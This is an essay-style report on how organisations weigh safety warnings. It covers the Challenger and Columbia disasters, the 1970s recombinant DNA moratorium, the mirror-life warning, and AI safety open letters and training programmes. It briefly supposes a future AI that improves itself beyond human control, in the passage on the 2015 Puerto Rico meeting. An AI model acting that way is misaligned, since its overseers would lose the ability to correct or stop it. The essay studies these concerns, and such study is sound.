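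Vaughan's explanation fits those years better than it fits the last evening. By then the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal and had told their managers so. The managers could give a customer's displeasure more weight than a warning without numbers without wanting, or even expecting, a disaster.

The disagreement affects what a reformer should do. Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment does little to deter people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. Making people more worried might not have helped either. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began an October 1985 report with "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the commission he had said so, but "not to the right people".

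### *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and set up a safety office at its headquarters. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

The foam's history was much like that of the seals. The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could harm the vehicle, but foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents it made, and managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, a large piece from the same area of the tank hit a booster, and NASA kept flying.

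The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three attempts by engineers to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have needed the military's help. The head of the mission management team looked for somebody with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody and ended the effort. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, and reminded his colleagues of the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

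As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. This time, they had to do so before they could get the pictures they needed as proof.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the reforms made after *Challenger* had not lasted. The headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. Pressure to meet a schedule had also returned, now for building the International Space Station. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com news story, quotes the board's judgement that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

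According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. The board therefore did not reach her theory independently, and its agreement is weaker support for her than it seems. The foam record and the abandoned requests for pictures are still strong evidence. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that a woman at a NASA lunch burst into tears and said to her, "I can't believe we did this again."

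### Permission to object

The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised engineers in 2009 for treating culture as something an organisation can install, like a computer's operating system. Kroll and colleagues apply her criticism to AI. They see companies adding benchmarks, documentation and "red team" exercises as though each one made the whole system safe, while safety reviewers have no power to stop a release. Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. Experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the role was assigned.

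Kroll and colleagues argue that even in a culture that allows a junior person to challenge a senior one, the challenge will succeed only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise the objector has to win the whole argument again each time, usually when a delay is most expensive. Hardy testified that nobody on the *Challenger* call was prevented from speaking, which may well be true, but the launch still went ahead.

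Kroll and colleagues find a partial model in the teams that keep large websites running. These teams persuade a company's leaders to agree in advance on an "error budget", a limit on how much failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds the limit, the company postpones new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but the teams deliberately make doing so burdensome, for instance by requiring a written review afterwards. The method suits website failures because a reputation for reliability is good for business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment to safety has to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

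NASA had something like an advance agreement before *Challenger*. After the nozzle ring failed to seal in April 1985, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, meaning nobody should launch until engineers had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it six times in a row, and the senior managers above him apparently did not know it existed. When staff and managers at an AI company disagree about releasing a model, a limit they agreed on beforehand will help little if the executive who wants the release can quietly waive it.

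## Biologists who halted their own research, from Asilomar to mirror life

Thiokol's engineers lost the argument over *Challenger* because they could not prove that a launch would be unsafe. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, even though they could not prove the experiments were dangerous and, as far as anyone knew, recombinant DNA had never hurt a person. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms.

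The first halt was private and came three years earlier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) begins with Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. When she described the plan on a summer course in 1971, her teacher Robert Pollack feared the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into the population, and he urged Berg to stop the work.

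Berg saw no real danger at first, and Mertz gave up the plan before he did. She was concerned about infection, but she had also taken a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the social uses of gene manipulation, and she thought society should decide whether it wanted genetic engineering. Berg suspended the work that winter. In the same year he had visited the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, where the "Memorial Laboratories" honour scientists who caught fatal diseases from their research. He later tested his staff's blood and found that they all had antibodies to SV40, although nobody was ill.

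Mertz's restraint lost her the chance to be the first to clone genes, which means having bacteria copy them. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much easier way to join DNA. She used it to make molecules that could have carried SV40 genes into bacteria, then destroyed the molecules in a steriliser. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied the same method to DNA that worried people less, cloned genes first, and became the legal inventors of the technique.

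### The Berg letter

Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. Scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. The committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also advised care in using animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop.

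The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They included Cohen, Boyer and Davis, who were among those best placed to do the work they were asking to pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed".

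The moratorium was fairly easy to observe. Berg's committee left most of molecular biology unrestricted and proposed an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who waited could expect an answer within months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and Boyer's was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, so a researcher who broke the pause would have had trouble hiding it. Researchers who ignored the pause also risked antagonizing the NIH, which funded much of the American work and whose director the committee had asked to draw up guidelines.

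Scientists also had reason to fear that outsiders would restrain them if they did not restrain themselves, though this fear is easier to document after the pause than before it. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for its own moratorium, and Cohen worked hard to oppose legislation.

### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment and set the governing principle that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

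| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes something known to be dangerous | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
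| Moderate | Cloning DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Giving the most virulent human pathogens resistance to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing; treatment of waste and outgoing air; bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory |

DNA from warm-blooded animals ranked as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

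Participants realised they could breed weakened strains of bacteria that were unable to survive outside a laboratory, which might improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They agreed to share these strains freely. This made safety a technical problem that molecular biologists could solve themselves, and each solution would let them do more experiments.

Berg and colleagues called the risk ratings interim and expected to revise them, perhaps at annual meetings. In July 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines for the research it funded. In Baum's terms, a mostly intrinsic measure had become an extrinsic one within two years. The guidelines did not bind privately funded work, a gap critics had pointed out before the NIH published them.

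### The race to clone insulin

By then some of the scientists had a commercial interest. Cohen had described the invention to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he signed. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the pause. Berg knew about the patent application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, but most people at Asilomar did not know about it. Robert Helling, who had worked on the research with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about the patent there and said that Cohen refused to discuss it. Stanford later argued that the patent would help safety because the university could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique.

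Yi describes a breach of the NIH's rules while several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), started an experiment with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. He believed the NIH had cleared the plasmid for use, but the NIH had approved it without yet certifying it. The scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria long enough to confirm that they had cloned rat insulin DNA. They eventually destroyed the bacteria. The university investigated only after rumours spread.

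The group then published the result in *Science*, naming a different plasmid. Some people doubted this account, because the NIH had certified the plasmid it named only three weeks before the experiment was complete. An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Ullrich seems to have made an honest mistake at the start, but it is harder to excuse continuing after the group had noticed the mistake.

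Genentech was in the same race as the group that ignored the rules, but it found a legal way around them. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the strictest containment, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so he hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines addressed the danger of putting unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA into bacteria, a danger that did not arise with a gene chemists had assembled piece by piece. Genentech's scientists had made insulin this way by September 1978. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

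The NIH began relaxing its guidelines for work on higher organisms in late 1978. Biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria apparently could not remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to use a stray animal gene. Some of the original fears had been too strong, but that does not make the pause a mistake, since the organisers had said at the time that their fears might prove too strong and had planned to adjust the rules.

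### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique for weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz's class at MIT, but he proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. The meeting therefore excluded the questions that had helped make Mertz stop.

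Baltimore's defence was that ethics and politics could obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. The participants did reach an agreement in their three and a half days, which they might not have done with eugenics on the agenda. Governments already had a treaty on weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty only partly justifies leaving weapons off the agenda, because the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret.

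Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own work. Roy Curtiss, a prominent researcher in the field, told the NIH that others might see the people who wrote its guidelines as having a vested interest, and suggested consulting a wider range of groups. In the scientists' favour, few outsiders understood the experiments well enough to rate them, and the ratings did slow the scientists' own research. But the burden fell unevenly. Stanley Falkow, who studied bacteria, complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest prohibitions applied to people who worked with microorganisms.

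### The warning about mirror life

Fifty years later, another group of biologists opposed a project that some of them had been working towards. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Mirror life would reverse these and every other molecule that has a handedness.

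Kate Adamala and John Glass, who both build artificial cells, began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain that they hoped to make drugs that the body would not break down and to study cells free of contamination. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

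In December 2024 Adamala, Glass and 36 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted the danger, but changed their minds after working through what a mirror bacterium would do outside the laboratory.

Immune systems largely recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would not fit immune receptors. In experiments, mirror proteins are hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system removes them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying, in people and in many other animals and plants. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes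 that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria might not starve in nature, even though much of the food there has the wrong handedness for them, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. *E. coli* can grow well on such nutrients, so its mirror version could too, and Adamala and colleagues say that many natural environments contain enough of these nutrients. Scientists could also engineer mirror bacteria to eat ordinary glucose.

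Using a weakened strain worked for recombinant DNA research, but it does not reassure the biologists concerned about mirror life. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Someone who had the bacterium could also remove the safeguard on purpose, which would be much easier than building the organism. Drugs might protect some people, but the WHO considers it probably impossible to protect every species at risk.

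Adamala and colleagues concede that their analysis is uncertain, but they conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the dangers are not extraordinary. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, the opposite of what Thiokol's engineers faced. They recommend banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which show promise as drugs.

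### Objections and official responses

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) quotes an expert who does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that a mirror bacterium would need an entire parallel biochemistry, and that nobody knows whether it would survive outside controlled conditions. The Congressional Research Service says that a moratorium in one country might slow useful research or drive scientists abroad.

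Mirror life is indeed far off. The scientists behind the warning estimated that building it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that waiting for better evidence is unsafe, because there may be few warning signs and, by the time someone succeeds, it could be too late to contain the organism. Robinson's doubt about how the organism would behave is harder to answer, since the direct test would be to build one. Researchers can still reduce the uncertainty by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

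Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after another meeting at Asilomar that February. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree, including several who had pursued the goal. Kalra and colleagues, however, note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and warn that some scientists may still try.

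Official bodies have mostly given advice. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The UK's national research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. The US National Academies held a workshop and published a record of the discussion. None of these steps makes it illegal to build a mirror bacterium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) was still explaining the basic facts to officials, with mirror life perhaps ten to thirty years away.

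### Why the biologists listened

Neither group needed an accident to convince it of the danger. This matters for superintelligence because people might not get a chance to learn from the first serious accident. In both cases the warning came from people who would have done the experiments themselves, who are among the trusted messengers on Baum's list. They could also describe how the harm would happen. Pollack's fear involved a known tumour virus and a bacterium that everybody carries. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said she could list the steps still needed to build a mirror cell, so the danger no longer seemed like science fiction to her.

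The personal stakes were different for Berg's staff, who already had antibodies to the virus they worked with and would have been infected first. Their case fits well with Manheim's claim that people attend to dangers that could hurt them personally. Mirror life fits it less well, because the danger is at least a decade away and would fall on everyone. But giving up the organism was a sacrifice for only a handful of mirror biologists, and their field lost almost nothing. Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories wanted to make mirror life, and that drug makers can produce mirror molecules without it.

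Insulin was different because companies and universities stood to gain from cloning it first, and the guidelines restricted work on a product that people with diabetes needed. The guidelines still had some effect, since UCSF investigated and Boyer changed his method, but scientists had begun to treat them as an obstacle. Genentech was also lucky that there was a safer way to make insulin.

Frontier AI companies are in a position closer to that of the labs in the insulin race than to that of the mirror-life researchers. A biologist can make mirror drugs without making mirror bacteria, but the more capable model an AI company hopes to sell may be what its safety researchers fear. AI researchers drew up the voluntary Asilomar AI Principles at the same conference centre in 2017, but their field has no single funder like the NIH that could make scientists' agreements a condition of their grants.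 Much of the money comes from investors who expect a return and would lose money from a pause, even if every researcher in the company thought it wise.

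## The effort to persuade and train AI researchers

The best-known early warnings about superintelligence came from people outside mainstream AI research, whereas the biologists Paul Berg and Kate Adamala warned other biologists about work they had planned to do themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By then the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had also voiced fears. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* is a history of the subject's growth from pure speculation.

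AI researchers had given some thought to safety. Their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, ran a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. But the field mostly rewarded other work. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that researchers usually called a system useful if it did a task such as translation or driving well, whatever its wider effect on the world. To compete with that work, safety had to become a topic that a respectable AI researcher could work on.

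### Puerto Rico and the first open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI developers together with people worried about AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. Researchers could therefore avoid sensational press coverage when they discussed whether a machine might rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind were on the panel about that question. Other sessions covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI.

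The open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI reliable and good for society: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It had just over 70 signatories on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre. The total later passed 11,000. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

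In Baum's terms, the institute had found trusted messengers, and it had framed the problem so that hardly anyone could reject it. The letter referred to "potential pitfalls" but did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it contained no request for anyone to stop doing anything. Sandberg, who signed, admitted that calling for beneficial AI might seem odd, since nobody in their right mind would want the opposite. A signature was therefore weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. LeCun, for example, later became one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

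Robert Atkinson, president of a technology think tank in Washington, still accused the campaign of "Luddite-induced paranoia". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) called it bizarre to describe the people behind the campaign as opponents of AI. The signatures were useful to the organisers because it is hard to dismiss a worry as ignorance of the technology when the people who built it have signed their names.

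### Paying researchers to work on safety

The letter also raised money. Musk said he was committing $10 million because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a further $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*), an average of less than $200,000 a team.

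Much of the money went to problems that an ordinary computer scientist would recognise. Three projects developed ways for an AI system to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Manuela Veloso, a former president of the professional society, worked on systems that explain their decisions. Its president at the time, Tom Dietterich, studied how a system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen and act cautiously in them. A MIRI researcher received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, so the programme funded the outsiders' question alongside work by leaders of the field.

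Grants are an extrinsic incentive, because a researcher can take the money without sharing the worry behind it. But they can still change what researchers in a field regard as normal. A student whose supervisor has a grant for safety research can write a thesis on the subject, publish the results and apply for jobs without believing in superintelligence. The institute also paid for part of Baum's paper on intrinsic measures.

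The money did not slow capabilities research. Before the end of 2015, Musk and another signatory, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to found OpenAI.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar. The biologists who met there in 1975 had matched precautions to particular experiments, but the AI researchers produced 23 general principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers drafted a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the participants, and let small groups rewrite it at the meeting. They kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

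The Research Culture Principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. The Race Avoidance Principle asks teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Another principle says that precautions against catastrophic risks should be in proportion to the risks' expected impact. More than 5,700 people have signed the principles, which do not assign anyone to check whether signatories follow them.

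Researchers who agreed on the wording could also disagree about the danger. One principle is to avoid assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists.

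Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, asked researchers and ethicists about the Research Culture Principle. All agreed with it, but several doubted it would work. Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, thought it suited universities better than companies, which need an advantage over their rivals. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, said "there is no AI community", only engineers, programmers and data scientists with no common identity. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme for an engineers' association, wanted somebody to give him a next step.

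Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, made the best case for starting with such vague norms. He wanted them in place "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, thought AI researchers could enforce the norms because they were scarce, and those whom every company wanted to hire could make demands about openness and which projects they worked on.

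In early 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Google set up a fast-track review to release AI products sooner. The Race Avoidance Principle had described this situation six years earlier but did not prevent it.

### Asking companies to stop

In a letter published on 22 March 2023, the institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

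The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not yet training GPT-5. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and other critics thought the letter emphasized a science-fiction disaster over the harms AI was already causing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

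For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter what they had meant by signing. They emailed 143 signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, but it shows that signing the letter did not always mean agreeing with it.

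Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies a justification for pausing. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to honor it. The biologists who paused in 1974 had far fewer competitors to monitor.

No company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". When the six months ended, the institute published signatories' calls for government action in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had lost the argument over a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

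On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI, but LeCun did not. Some newspapers suspected that the executives wanted publicity, or rules that would suit their own companies. Within days, the American president and the British prime minister cited the warning when they agreed to work together on AI safety.

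The statement described the danger in much stronger terms than the 2015 letter but did not commit its signatories to anything. An executive could sign it and keep training larger models, as all three did. They may have been sincere, since each could believe that the technology might kill everyone and that his own company was the safest one to build it.

### The call for a prohibition

The institute's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, went further than a pause. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does use the word "prohibition", though, and gives no way to measure consensus or public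 support.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported over 50,000, and by September 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. The signatories again included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The three company heads who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one.

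DeepMind's founders signed the document that called for more research, and the heads of all three companies signed the one that called for making AI safety a priority. None of the three heads signed either of the documents that would have required their companies to give something up.

The campaign's audience had changed too. The institute had begun by trying to change what developers want, and was now asking voters and governments to constrain them. In 2015 it shut out the press so that researchers could talk freely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the 2025 statement together with a poll released by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

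### Training people for safety research

Other organisations kept trying to change who works in the field. One plan, circulated among people concerned about AI, was to recruit every capabilities researcher individually into safety research until somebody had solved alignment. Its supporters hoped to give safety more prestige. Prestige doesn't depend only on pay, and a job at an oil company, for example, now carries less prestige than its salary might suggest.

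Critics of the plan pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments for AI risk and remained unconvinced. A clumsy campaign might annoy other researchers, or give a reckless person the idea of racing to build AGI. One supporter answered that fewer than 1,000 people do most of the work that advances general capabilities, so supporters didn't need to persuade the whole field.

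Recruiting capabilities researchers to work on safety might speed up safety research more than it slows capabilities. Suppose each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, and 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. Moving one person from capabilities to safety increases the safety effort by 1 per cent but reduces the capabilities effort by only 0.01 per cent. On this reasoning, it matters little whether a recruit comes from a capabilities team or straight from university, and students are easier to persuade.

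Most training aims at people who are early in their careers or already interested. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups read and discuss the main arguments and research. MATS, a fellowship programme, pairs participants with experienced researchers who supervise a project for several months. Experienced supervisors have been scarce from the start. One early bootcamp took roughly 30 of 500 applicants, and AI Safety Camp, which organises research projects for newcomers, took about 40 of 200. People who have to wait may lose interest, and a field with too few mentors cannot train thousands of new people even if it persuades them.

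The people who run programmes like these tend to judge them by how many former participants now work in AI safety. That is a reasonable check on whether the training leads to jobs, but it is weak evidence of persuasion. People who apply for a safety fellowship already care about safety, and a selective programme picks those most likely to have found such work anyway. A fair test would compare accepted applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed a place. Where the count comes from a survey, graduates who left the field may also be less inclined to answer, which would make the count too high. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether the graduates' work made any system safer, or whether their employers would have released the same models at the same time without them.

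### What specialists hoped for

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked each to imagine that the field had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. Eight mentioned technical solutions and seven mentioned regulation. Six said the field would have spread a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers, and three people stressed safety culture in particular.

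Their reason was that people usually ignore safety when a technology is new. Noah Siegel expected developers to compare AI with early aircraft, which crashed but were worth it in the end. That attitude is dangerous if the first serious failure could be a global disaster. These specialists therefore wanted developers to work more like people who build nuclear reactors, with a set process for deciding whether a new model is safe to use. Two of them thought demonstrations of what models can do would persuade developers better than argument. Ajeya Cotra hoped tests on current models would reveal a trend towards danger early enough for a company to follow a plan it had already written down.

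The people who expressed these hopes already took the risk seriously, and McLean calls his work a qualitative interpretation of a loose set of conversations. Surveys of AI researchers in general better show how far the mindset has spread. But the interviews are useful because the specialists also criticized their own side. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, such as those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which may help explain why many engineers were slow to listen. Eight found the field too insular, and two of them complained that its jargon made it sound like a cult. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Nora Belrose, one of McLean's interviewees, has argued that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models during a pause, and that AI might then advance abruptly when it ended.

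David Krueger doubted that laws alone would be enough, for much the same reason as Baum. He said that most drivers treat speed limits as optional, and that people could treat AI rules the same way if they do not see them as legitimate.

### Whether to join the companies

Many people who train in AI safety go to work for the companies they worry about, and McLean's interviewees disagreed about whether that helps. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies exist, because they may have brought AGI closer and encouraged a race. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies.

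The comparison is uncomfortable, but a climate scientist can study warming without working for an oil company, while a researcher who wants to examine the most capable AI models may need a job at one of the few companies that have them. If everyone worried about safety refused these jobs, less worried people would fill them. Jamie Bernardi even thought that OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had shown the public and governments what was coming.

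Three interviewees thought the field was too close to the companies. Employees who own shares, or want to be on the winning team, may find reasons to think their employer is careful enough. Contracts can also limit what staff say about a company, in some cases for life after they leave. Adam Gleave wanted more independent voices, for example in universities, and more willingness to criticise.

Safety research can also speed up AI progress. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it more likely to do what its users ask, and also makes it a better product. Cotra thought research that greatly improves people's understanding or control of AI was worth doing even if it speeds progress. She compared developers to drivers heading through fog towards a cliff, who will go faster if somebody clears the fog but will at least see the edge. This assumes the drivers will turn when they see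 it, but in a race they may be afraid to turn first.

Some campaigners would use stigma, the last item on Baum's list, to make building frontier AI less prestigious, since they cannot match the salaries AI companies pay. They would spare people merely associated with the field. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company is a hard case, because they may be both restraining the company and making it look responsible. Stigma might also drive out the employees most likely to object from within, such as those who appealed in July 2026 for the means to slow AI down.

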